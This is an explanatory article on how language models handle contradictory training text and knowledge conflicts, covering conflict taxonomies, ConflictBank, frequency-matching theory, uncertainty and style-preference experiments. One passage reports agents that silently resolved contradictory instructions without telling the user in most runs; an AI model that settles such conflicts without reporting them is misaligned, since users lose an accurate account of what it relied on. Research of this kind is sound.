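# Contradictory statements in training data and conflicting knowledge inside language models

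## Contradictions in training text and the kinds of knowledge conflict

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, books, news, encyclopedias and other writing, and it acquires factual knowledge in the process. Nobody checks the whole collection for consistency, so two pages that give different birth years for the same painter can both go into the training data. Researchers who study knowledge conflicts ask whether a model trained on such material keeps both answers, keeps some record that its sources differ, or ends up with only one version.

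Mira Halden is a fictional economist with one degree, from one university. A training collection contains 100 documents that mention the degree. According to 70 of them, she studied at University A, and according to the other 30, she studied at University B. None mentions the discrepancy.

### How a model gets from documents to an answer

Before training, software cuts all the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Together, these probabilities are called the next-token probability distribution. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the token that actually came next in each document becomes a little more probable. After the words "Mira Halden studied at University", the relevant tokens are "A"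 and "B". The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

A decoding rule turns the distribution into an answer by picking tokens from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives University A a probability of 0.7 and University B a probability of 0.3. (Whether training really leads to such numbers is a separate question, with its own theory and experiments.) Greedy decoding outputs University A every time, so a user who sees only the output cannot tell this model from one that gives University A 0.999. Sampling outputs University B about three times in ten.

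A setting called temperature, written T, changes how adventurous the sampling is. It replaces each probability p<sub>i</sub> with

p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 University A's probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.84, and at T = 2 it drops to about 0.60. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The same weights can therefore produce consistent or mixed answers depending on a setting unrelated to what the model learned.

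A model trained only on next-token prediction is a base model. Developers usually train it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. The result is a post-trained model, the kind most people use in chat. Continued pretraining instead resumes next-token training on new documents. Researchers often use it because planting a contradiction in an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch.

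A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), contrasts this with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt and includes the user's words, the earlier conversation, and documents fetched by a search tool. Fetching documents and placing them in the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation.

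### How a body of text comes to contradict itself

Some contradictions are simple mistakes. English Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article on Costa gives a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* and estimate how common such contradictions are. They break the encyclopedia into atomic facts, short self-contained statements each giving one piece of information, and count a fact as inconsistent if anything elsewhere in Wikipedia contradicts it.

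The researchers drew 700 atomic facts at random from a 1 November 2024 snapshot of English Wikipedia. An automated search agent flagged 44 as suspect, and human checkers confirmed that 23 were inconsistent, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across all of English Wikipedia, that interval implies between 37.6 and 121.9 million inconsistent facts. The estimate is a lower bound because the agent may have missed some.

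Most of these contradictions are mundane. Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 inconsistent facts from Wikipedia's more important articles and sorted them by type. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7%, and 23.0% of the total were off by a single unit, often in a date. Another 14.8% were direct logical contradictions, where one passage negates another or gives a different answer where only one can be true. Mira Halden's two universities would belong in this group. The problem also affects test sets such as AmbigQA, whose questions should each have one answer. There, 4.0% of the answers contradict something else in Wikipedia, so a model can be marked wrong for repeating a statement found in Wikipedia.

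The 3.3% figure counts facts with at least one contradiction but ignores how often each version appears. A date that is right in 500 places and wrong in one counts the same as a date on which the articles are evenly split, even though the two cases would give a model very different training evidence. Wikipedia is also fairly consistent compared with the rest of the web. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of conflicting information in language processing, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence.

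Other contradictions come from real disputes rather than errors such as a mistyped birth year. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) uses two fact-checking datasets in which other researchers had paired claims with evidence. Of 1,084 health claims, 477 had both supporting and refuting evidence, as did 154 of 808 climate claims. Those researchers chose claims worth checking, so the shares are weak evidence about text in general. But they do show that a careful reader would find respectable sources on both sides of some questions.

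Some contradictions arise over time between statements that were each correct when written. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, found Mount Everest listed at 8,849 metres in the English edition and 8,848 metres in another, and attributed the difference to a recent update. Outdated pages stay online, and training collections include them alongside newer ones. If the documents about Halden concerned her employer instead of her degree, 70 older ones might have correctly placed her at University A when they were written and 30 newer ones at University B, so the majority would be out of date.

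Statements can seem to contradict each other because two people share a name. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington, the first president of the United States, and a jazz trombonist of the same name born in 1907, to show that a question about "the occupation of George Washington" can have two true answers. The automated systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people who shared a name. One case involved the gunmaker Jonathan Browning, born in 1805, and his son Jonathan, born in 1859. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 5,000 questions around entities that share a name, and found that such conflicts significantly degraded the answers of models working from retrieved documents. There may also be two economists called Mira Halden, in which case nothing in the 100 documents is false.

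Finally, Wikipedia's language editions can contradict one another. Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages, and *Where's Waldo?* (2026) points out that articles on the same subject are not merely translations, because separate communities write and maintain them. In the tables that Cappa and colleagues examined, the death rate for climbers on K2 is 29.5% in Chinese, 26.5% in Italian, and 26.4% in German when calculated from the raw counts. Their study was a small pilot on geography articles, but other work points to larger divisions. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) describes the encyclopedia as a federation of "epistemic communities". It reports earlier findings that non-English editions cite millions of sources absent from the English one, and that sources judged unreliable by editors in one language often remain in use in others.

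Accounts of contentious history differ along group lines. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes a comparison by Oeberst and colleagues of articles on 35 conflicts between groups, in which each language edition portrayed its own side as less immoral and less responsible than the opponent. Because the version of events correlates with the language of the page, a model can use the language to predict which version will follow.

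### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Contradictory training text is only one way a model can encounter incompatible claims. Xu and colleagues divide knowledge conflicts into three kinds, depending on whether the two claims are both in the prompt, both in the weights, or one in each. This division has become the usual one.

A context-memory conflict is a clash between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge. For example, a user pastes in a page that lists Halden as a graduate of University B, but the model would answer University A without it. Liu and Roth give a realistic example about the head of Amazon Web Services, in which the document in the prompt names Matt Garman, who started in June 2024, but the answer from the model's memory is Andy Jassy. Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts to two main causes, outdated knowledge in the model and misinformation planted in the document.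 The model should rely on the document in the first case and on its parametric knowledge in the second.

When two passages in the same prompt contradict each other, the conflict is inter-context. For example, a search tool might fetch two biographies of Halden that name different universities. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) gave software agents a stored note about the user's habits and a file of standard procedures that contradicted it. In one scenario, the note described the user deploying to one server address, but the file required another. Across 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the agents did not consistently follow either source, and in 89% of runs the agent did not mention the contradiction. A model may therefore resolve a disagreement without reporting it even when both claims are in its prompt.

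Intra-memory conflict is inconsistency within the knowledge stored in a model's weights, so it can arise without any document in the prompt. For example, a model answers University A when asked "Which university did Mira Halden attend?" but continues with University B when given "Mira Halden's alma mater is" to complete. Researchers had studied this kind least when Xu and colleagues wrote their overview. Of the eleven evaluation datasets they list, five concern context-memory conflict, five inter-context conflict, and one intra-memory conflict. Later authors have kept the division, sometimes with small changes of wording. For instance, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) describe intra-memory conflict in *MILLSTONE* as a divergence between pieces of learned knowledge that different prompting strategies bring out.

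Researchers agree more on how to divide knowledge conflicts than on what to call them. An earlier survey, *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), lists only two kinds. It uses "internal conflict" for a clash between the model and the retrieved documents, though a reader could easily take the term to mean a clash inside the model. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "retrieved" and "embedded" conflicts.

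| Where the two claims are | Xu and colleagues | Su and colleagues | *Trends in Integration* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in the prompt, one in the weights | context-memory | retrieved | internal |
| Both in the prompt | inter-context | retrieved | external |
| Both in the weights | intra-memory | embedded | no term |

### Sorting conflicts by cause

Conflicts also differ in cause, which can't be inferred from where the claims appear. Su and colleagues built ConflictBank, a large benchmark, around three causes: false statements (misinformation conflicts), knowledge that changes over time (temporal conflicts), and words or names with more than one meaning (semantic conflicts). For Halden, a fabricated degree from University B would create a misinformation conflict, a move from one employer to the other would create a temporal conflict, and another person with the same name would create a semantic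 conflict.

To build the benchmark, Su and colleagues took about 2.9 million claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, and swapped the object for another of the same type. This swap alone produced a misinformation conflict. For a temporal conflict they added a future date, as in the claim that Elon Musk is the chief executive of Google in 2035. For a semantic conflict they gave the subject a new description, such as that of a different Elon Musk who studied at Carnegie Mellon University. A language model then wrote supporting evidence for each claim in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. Automatic filters removed refusals, evidence that did not support its claim, and pairs that did not conflict. This left 7,453,853 pairs of claim and evidence, along with 553,117 questions.

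In one set of experiments, Su and colleagues put the evidence in the prompt. They kept only questions that a model could already answer correctly, and measured how often it stuck to its original answer:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

When the only document supported the substitute, every model scored below 50%, so the models usually followed the document rather than their memory. When the prompt also contained a document that agreed with the model's memory, every model scored above 50%. The order of the documents also mattered. When the contradicting document came last, the ratio was 56.44% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 38.97% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

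A second set of experiments is closer to the Halden case. Su and colleagues continued the pretraining of three models on mixtures of original and conflicting text in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3, plus a control without conflicting text. Each run used 1.06 billion tokens. They then asked the models questions with no document in the prompt. When one-third of the text was conflicting, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% in Llama 2 7B and by 37.6% in Mistral 7B, and it fell further as that proportion grew. (The paper's description of its set-up lists Llama 3 8B instead of the Llama 2 model named in its results.) When the researchers placed the original evidence before the question, the models returned to their earlier performance.

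Contradictory text changes what a model answers from memory, even when it is a minority of the training text. The experiment does not show whether the model keeps both versions, because it scored only the most probable of four options on each multiple-choice question. A model whose probability for University A fell from 0.9 to 0.4, with 0.6 on University B, would get the same score as one that had dropped University A altogether. The proportions also describe the whole mixture, so they do not isolate the case of a single fact that appears twice in one version and once in the other.

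It is also unclear how much of ConflictBank is strictly contradictory. A claim about 2035 is compatible with a claim about today, and two men with the same name can have different degrees. Su and colleagues themselves found that adding the year or a description of the person to the question lowered Llama 3 70B's memorization ratio from 67.52% to 8.31%. Much of the apparent conflict had been ambiguity about which question the user was asking, which the added details resolved. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that ConflictBank reduces conflicts to binary factual mismatches and so captures little of the complexity of real ones.

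Liu and Roth's *Conflicts in Texts* is broader, covering conflicts in natural text on the web, human annotation, and interactions with models. It divides conflicts in web text into factual conflicts, which stem from ambiguity or contradictory evidence, and conflicts of opinion, such as whether animals should have legal rights. Checking can't settle a conflict of opinion the way a university registry could settle the question of Halden's degree.

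Their inclusion of annotation is useful because annotators disagree too. For the sentence "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich", most annotators chose "negative" and a minority chose "neutral". Dataset builders commonly keep only the majority label. This removes the disagreement before training starts, so a model's failure to represent it comes from the dataset. Liu and Roth add that models trained on majority labels do poorly on examples where annotators were divided.

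### Two definitions of intra-memory conflict

The phrase "intra-memory conflict" is ambiguous, which affects how one reads much of the evidence. Xu and colleagues, in their main discussion, define it by behaviour, as a model giving different responses to inputs that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Su and colleagues define their embedded conflict by its cause, discrepancies within the training text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses both definitions and adds a third. Its abstract defines the conflict as inconsistent information encoded in the model's parameters, while its review of earlier work defines it as different responses to similar inputs. In its experiments, the conflict is a pair of biographies of one person that differ in only one attribute, such as the university.

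Contradictory training text may often produce conflicting knowledge in a model's weights, which then makes its answers unstable. But contradictory text doesn't always lead to unstable answers, and answers can be unstable without it.

Even if every document about a second economist gives University A, a model may still answer University B to some phrasings of the question. Xu and colleagues list three sources of unstable answers, and regard the first, the training text, as the fundamental one. The second is random sampling, which can produce different answers even to an identical prompt. The third is knowledge editing, a family of techniques for changing a particular fact directly in the model's weights. An edit may change the answer for some phrasings and not for others.

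Plain ignorance can have a similar effect. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of static, changing and disputed facts, notes that both a lack of information and competing information can spread a model's probability over several answers. A model that has seen little text about the second economist may be guessing. It may also have the right answer stored but fail to retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on cases where a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase of it wrong, and takes this as a sign that the model may have the fact without stable access to it.

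Training text can also contradict itself without making a model's answers inconsistent. In the Halden example, with 70 documents for University A and 30 for University B, a model might answer University A for every phrasing under greedy decoding. By the behavioural definition, this model has no conflict, but by the causal definition it does, because its training text contradicts itself. Its weights might still give University B a probability of 0.3 at each prompt, which greedy decoding would hide, or they might give it almost none. Neither consistent nor inconsistent answers across rewordings therefore prove whether the training text was consistent.

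The causal definition is cleaner in principle but hard to apply to an existing model. Developers often keep their training data private. Even with full access, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, it is hard to estimate how often a specific fact appears in a collection of modern size, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways. Much of the firmest evidence therefore comes from facts that researchers invent. The same paper uses statements such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", about a disease and a remedy that have no obvious tie to anything real. Experimenters can then decide exactly how many training documents carry each version of a claim and observe the effect on the model.

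## What next-token training should do with incompatible claims: the theory

A model that fitted the 100 documents about Mira Halden as well as possible would give University A a probability of 0.7 and University B a probability of 0.3. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the statements is called frequency matching. Real models may deviate from it, but experimenters use it as the baseline for judging what happened to the minority version.

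### Why the best prediction equals the share of the documents

Each time the model predicts a token, training computes a loss of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 when q is 0.99 and 4.6 when q is 0.01. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

Suppose that all 100 documents open with the words "Mira Halden studied at University", followed by "A" in 70 of them and "B" in 30. Nothing in the text so far distinguishes one case from another, so the model has to give "A" the same probability q every time. Any probability on a third token would only raise the loss, so "B" gets 1 − q. The average loss is then

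L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

and its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). The slope is zero only where 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7. The loss at that point is 0.611. It is higher on both sides: 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. A model that put 0.99 on University A would do better on 70 documents but so much worse on the other 30 that its average loss would more than double, to 1.389.

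The same balance appears in the individual training steps. According to *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), the gradient of one training token on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, is the model's prediction minus what the text contained. A document naming University A therefore raises A's score in proportion to 1 − q, and a document naming University B lowers it in proportion to q. At q = 0.7, the effects of 70 documents naming A and 30 naming B cancel out (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7).

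For a whole training collection, Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the text by distinct context, meaning the exact sequence of tokens before the prediction. The loss then splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL divergence from the data to the model

The entropy measures how unpredictable the next tokens are, and no model can reduce it. For Halden, it is 0.611, as found above. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree for every context.

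But this result applies only to identical contexts, and real documents rarely share their wording. If the text before the university's name were different in all 100 documents, each context would occur once, and a model that fit the data perfectly would reproduce each document's own version. Given a new wording, the model would produce the probability of 0.7 only if it treated the old wordings as interchangeable.

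### From probabilities to a visible answer

Even a model that matches the frequencies exactly may never answer "University B" to a user. Greedy decoding never produces that answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the model answers "University A" about 84% of the time, and a sample of ten answers would still include no "University B" about 19% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer may therefore still have learned the minority version.

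### Mixing sources

Wording often hints at where a text comes from, and different kinds of text may favour different answers. A simple model of this treats the output as a mixture of sources:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(answer | source s) × P(source s | prompt)

The first factor is how often a source gives the answer, and the second is how strongly the prompt resembles that source. The formula holds exactly if the prompt affects the answer only through what it reveals about the source.

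Suppose that source 1 consists of formal biographies, which name University A 95% of the time, and source 2 of forum posts, which name it 20% of the time. If two-thirds of the documents are biographies, University A's overall share is still 0.7. Now one user writes a formal prompt, which points to source 1 with a probability of 80%, and another writes a casual one, which points to it with a probability of only 30%:

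formal: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80

casual: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425

Under greedy decoding, the first user gets University A and the second gets University B. The answer changes when the probability of source 1 crosses 40%. This is an intra-memory conflict by the behavioural definition, even though the weights are the same in both cases and the model fits its training text perfectly.

Training should also push a model to use clues about a text's source. If the source could always be identified from the text, the lowest possible loss on Halden's university would drop from 0.611 to about 0.30, so a model that used the clues would have a lower loss than one that ignored them.

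*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a closely related formula. It sums over the ways an imagined writer might turn beliefs into words, weighting each by how strongly the prompt implies it. The writer might be reporting an outcome they have seen, for example, or guessing at one they haven't. A prompt can therefore change the answer by suggesting a different task, as well as a different source. Both formulas describe only output probabilities, so neither requires the network to contain a separate component for each source or writer.

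### Why a 50/50 split is ambiguous

If a model assigns each of the two universities a probability of 0.5, it may have learned that the documents split evenly between them, or it may have no information about Halden except that economists usually attend one of the two.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where the uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of extra data would improve on a 50% prediction. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that either kind can make a language model's answers vary.

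Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show why one probability cannot distinguish randomness in the outcome from a predictor's lack of knowledge. A predictor may output 50% heads because it knows a coin is fair, or because it cannot tell which of two coins with opposite biases is being tossed. Either way it is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. Half the tosses that get a 50% forecast land heads.

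Johnson and colleagues propose training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, with the first answer given as input when the model predicts the second. If one of the two biased coins lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, then after one head, the chance of another from the same coin rises from 0.5 to 0.82. For a coin known to be fair, it stays at 0.5. Similarly, in Halden's case, reading one document does not help predict the next if the documents are evenly split, but if they all agree and the model is only uncertain which answer they give, one document is enough to predict the rest. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on such pairs also gives the likely size of the error in its single-answer probabilities. However, ordinary pretraining data does not come as labelled pairs of independent answers.

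Another approach is to imagine many models that all fit the training data. If each gives 0.5 to each university, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half are sure of University A and half are sure of University B, their average is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is epistemic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the corresponding Bayesian decomposition:

total uncertainty = expected entropy of each model's output + mutual information between output and parameters

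The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. According to the paper, this decomposition is hard to compute in practice for large language models because they have many parameters, which are often inaccessible.

Which of the two kinds an uncertainty belongs to also depends on the information available. In the paper's example, two classes that overlap on one feature may become separable once a second is added. For Halden, the source is such a feature. The 70/30 split looks like noise until one takes the source into account, which makes most documents fairly predictable. The kind of uncertainty also depends on what one is trying to predict. Uncertainty over which university the next document will name may be irreducible, but uncertainty over where Halden really studied comes from missing knowledge that a university registry could supply.

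Actual models produce the same ambiguous pattern. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses named Arthur Meighen and others Robert Borden, who handed over to him that July, so the question was unclear. On a question about the energy changes in a flashlight, ten responses split evenly because some missed that a battery stores chemical energy. The counts alone would not distinguish these cases, but the explanations in the responses did, and the researchers had a second model read them for clues. After they clarified the questions, uncertainty fell greatly in the cases the second model had attributed to ambiguity, and hardly at all in those it had attributed to missing knowledge.

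Methods that reduce uncertainty to one number do worse when the uncertainty has mixed causes. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 methods on five models, scoring each by how well it picked out bad answers for rejection (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). All 16 methods scored lower on the questions with several acceptable answers than on those with a single answer. The score for using the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.580 to 0.417, and the score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The study did not test questions on which sources contradict each other, so it is evidence by analogy for a case like Halden's.

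### Why token probabilities are not beliefs

Wagner and Abend argue against reading a probability of 0.7 as a model's belief that Halden probably went to University A, because the same number can represent three different quantities.

When a base model completes a sentence, it should give University A a probability equal to the share of documents that name it. A model optimized for accuracy should instead put all its probability on University A, even if that answer is far from certain. Always answering University A matches a randomly chosen document 70% of the time, while sampling in proportion to the documents matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The probability that Halden really studied there depends instead on how reliable the documents are, and could be low if all 70 copied one mistaken press release.

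What text says can differ from the facts even when no writer makes a mistake. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. They also consider a model that reproduces a survey of American adults on the shape of the Earth, answering "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. It would assert that the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten, and the user would not learn in any of them that people disagree. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model describe the split in a single answer. They call stating probabilities in the output, in words or numbers, second-order prediction.

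The distinction affects how researchers should test for frequency matching. In another of Wagner and Abend's examples, a model completing "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often it follows that phrase in text. If "are" is the most common next word, a model asked which word is most likely to follow should give it a probability near 1. Likewise, a low probability for University B in reply to a direct question would be weak evidence that the model had lost that answer. Giving a base model an unfinished sentence to complete is a better test.

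Token probabilities can still be informative about truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. However, most writing about typical exam questions is probably correct, so the answers that appear most often are also the most likely to be right. This may not hold for contested facts. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state in words are often badly calibrated, which they attribute to limited knowledge and reasoning that further training could improve. Their argument about what the numbers mean is strong, but it does not establish that stated probabilities are already reliable.

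### What the hallucination theorems assume

The best-known theory of why models state falsehoods leaves contradictory training text almost untouched. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, that no rule could predict. They assume that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all of them are true. They also assume that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and, in the simplest version, that every claim absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. With high probability, then:

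hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms

If half of the posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of its own statements about lunches.

In this set-up a fact is anything the documents state with non-zero probability, so both of Halden's universities would count as facts. Kalai and Vempala note that they could drop the assumption of clean data without changing the result. But the bound concerns claims the model has never seen, and the documents name University A 70 times and University B 30 times, so the theorem does not predict how often a model will give either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the theory to prompts and "I don't know" answers but again assume error-free training text. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of errors and do not treat it formally.

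Their later paper explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If scaling the probabilities of all the more likely responses by a common factor would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. But calibration is a weaker property than frequency matching. Suppose 90% of the documents about one economist name University A, but only 50% of those about another do. A model that gives University A a 70% probability for both is calibrated on average but matches neither frequency.

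### Where the ideal can fail

Softmax, the function that the standard output layer uses to turn logits into probabilities, never returns exactly zero, so the model always makes the small error of giving some probability to universities that no document mentions. Thrampoulidis shows that a linear output layer can get ever closer to the entropy limit, without reaching it, as its weights grow without bound, but only if the data meet two conditions. They must allow the layer to set the right gaps between the scores of answers that do occur (log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for University A over University B), and to push every other token's score down without changing those gaps. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model, the layer can approach the limit if the embedding, the list of numbers that summarises the context, is at least as long as the vocabulary.

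Limited capacity is a more practical problem. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) study contexts that k different tokens can follow with equal probability. They find that the number of such contexts an output layer can store is proportional to 1/k, so a two-way disagreement takes up about twice as much room as a settled fact. It is also slower to learn at first, and its training signal is noisier because each document shows only one of the answers. In the ideal case, an embedding needs only 2k numbers, or four for two answers, so its length is not an obstacle.

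Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial text whose true next-word probabilities they knew. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model fitted the more ambiguous ones worse, and its errors consisted of giving probability to words that never followed. Error also rose with ambiguity in OLMo-2 1B, a real language model, when they used the larger OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in for the truth. If Halden's case is similar, an overstretched model would move some probability to University C instead of dropping University B. The effect might be small, since many of the tested contexts had far more than two plausible continuations.

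Having few training examples also causes problems. Zucchet and colleagues found that models fit rare contexts worse than common ones. A handful of documents can also misrepresent the wider disagreement. If writers in general favour University A by seven to three, there is a 34% chance that three independent documents all name it, and a model trained on those three would have no examples of the minority claim to learn from.

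Finally, models generalise across facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* compares its models with the best predictor that treats all entities alike. A model that had learned little about Halden might behave like that predictor and give her the university that most economists attended, regardless of what is written about her. Generalisation may also lead a model to prefer the answer that fits a broader pattern. Experiments can test this by making right and wrong answers equally frequent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 0.500, so any other score suggests that something besides frequency affects the model's answers.

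### Four hypotheses

There are four main possibilities for what a real model does with incompatible claims. Under frequency matching, it keeps each answer in proportion to its share. Under majority collapse, nearly all the probability goes to the most frequent answer. Source-conditional answering means that the answer depends on which kind of source the prompt resembles. With explicit representation of disagreement, the model holds the information that sources differ and can report it. For Halden they predict:

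| Hypothesis | Base model completing a neutral sentence | Same sentence in a formal or casual style | Question about whether sources agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | A 0.7, B 0.3 | little change | no prediction |
| Majority collapse | A close to 1 | A close to 1 in both | no mention of B |
| Source-conditional answering | a weighted average of the sources | A 0.80 if formal, 0.425 if casual | no prediction |
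| Explicit representation of disagreement | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction | a report that some sources say A and others B |

Frequency matching and majority collapse produce the same greedy answers to a neutral prompt, so telling them apart requires the model's probabilities or many samples. The hypotheses can also overlap. A model may match frequencies within each source, and so answer differently depending on the prompt's style, whether or not it can report that the sources differ.

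Explicit representation has the least support from the theory. None of the 100 documents mentions the discrepancy, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss on them without producing a sentence such as "sources disagree about where she studied". It would have to learn to write such sentences from other texts, in which people compare conflicting accounts, and then do the same for Halden.

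## Experiments on style and source: which of two equally frequent claims a model adopts

If 50 documents about Mira Halden named University A and 50 named University B, a model that matched frequencies would give each a probability of 0.5. Majority collapse would not predict either answer, because neither would have a majority. If a model consistently favoured one version, the cause would have to be something other than the counts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in *Formality is Favored* by writing the two versions in different styles.

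### Newspapers against novels

Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people with help from GPT-4, giving each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then created a second version of each person with all five facts changed. For each style, they prepared 50 templates with gaps for the name and the facts. A novel template might open with "Once upon a time". To compare newspapers with novels, they presented one version of a person in five newspaper-style texts and the other in five novel-style texts. They trained Llama 2 7B on these texts for five epochs, or passes through the data, using the ordinary next-token loss.

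They tested the model on pairs of short, plain sentences. For Halden, one sentence would say that she received education at University A, and the other at University B. The pairwise preference score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the first style's version the higher probability:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[p(s<sub>A,i</sub>) > p(s<sub>B,i</sub>)]

Here N is the number of pairs, s<sub>A,i</sub> and s<sub>B,i</sub> are the two sentences in pair i, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no overall lean. "Preference" refers only to this ranking of probabilities.

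| First style against second | Score with plain test sentences | Score with novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, novels | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Scientific reports, novels | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Newspapers, social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific reports, social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Newspapers, scientific reports | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media, novels | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Good spelling, poor spelling | 59.5% | not reported |

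Models adopted claims written in formal styles more often than conflicting claims in informal ones, and split about evenly when both styles were formal or both informal. The results varied widely by attribute. Models adopted the newspaper's claim over the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers, and the claim in well-spelled text over the one in poorly spelled text for 74.5% of birth dates but 48.1% of majors.

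The pattern also appeared in other models. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version favoured the newspaper claim 77.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, trained on translated templates, did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. When ten styles each gave a different version of the same people, the models most favoured the versions in textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia-style text.

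Li and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on one style at a time, with no conflicting versions. The model learned newspaper and scientific-report texts faster than informal ones and ended up answering more multiple-choice questions about them correctly. When versions conflict, a model may therefore adopt the formal one simply because it is easier to learn from. Presentation can affect learning even when credibility is not at issue. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented events and found that bare, structured lists of facts improved question answering less than varied documents such as news articles and blog posts.

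Word order could have a similar effect. A sentence that gives a birth date before the name does not train the model to produce the date from the name. The paper's sample newspaper and novel texts both put the date first, but the 50 templates for one style may do so more often than those for the other. Such a difference could contribute to the unusually large gap for birth dates.

### Whether the wording of the test decides the answer

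The source-mixture formula predicts that a prompt written like a novel will make a model favour the version found in novels. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting the test sentences in the style of a novel. Models still favoured the newspaper version, at an average of 64.8% compared with 63.9% for the original sentences, and the researchers concluded that the style of the test had no significant effect.

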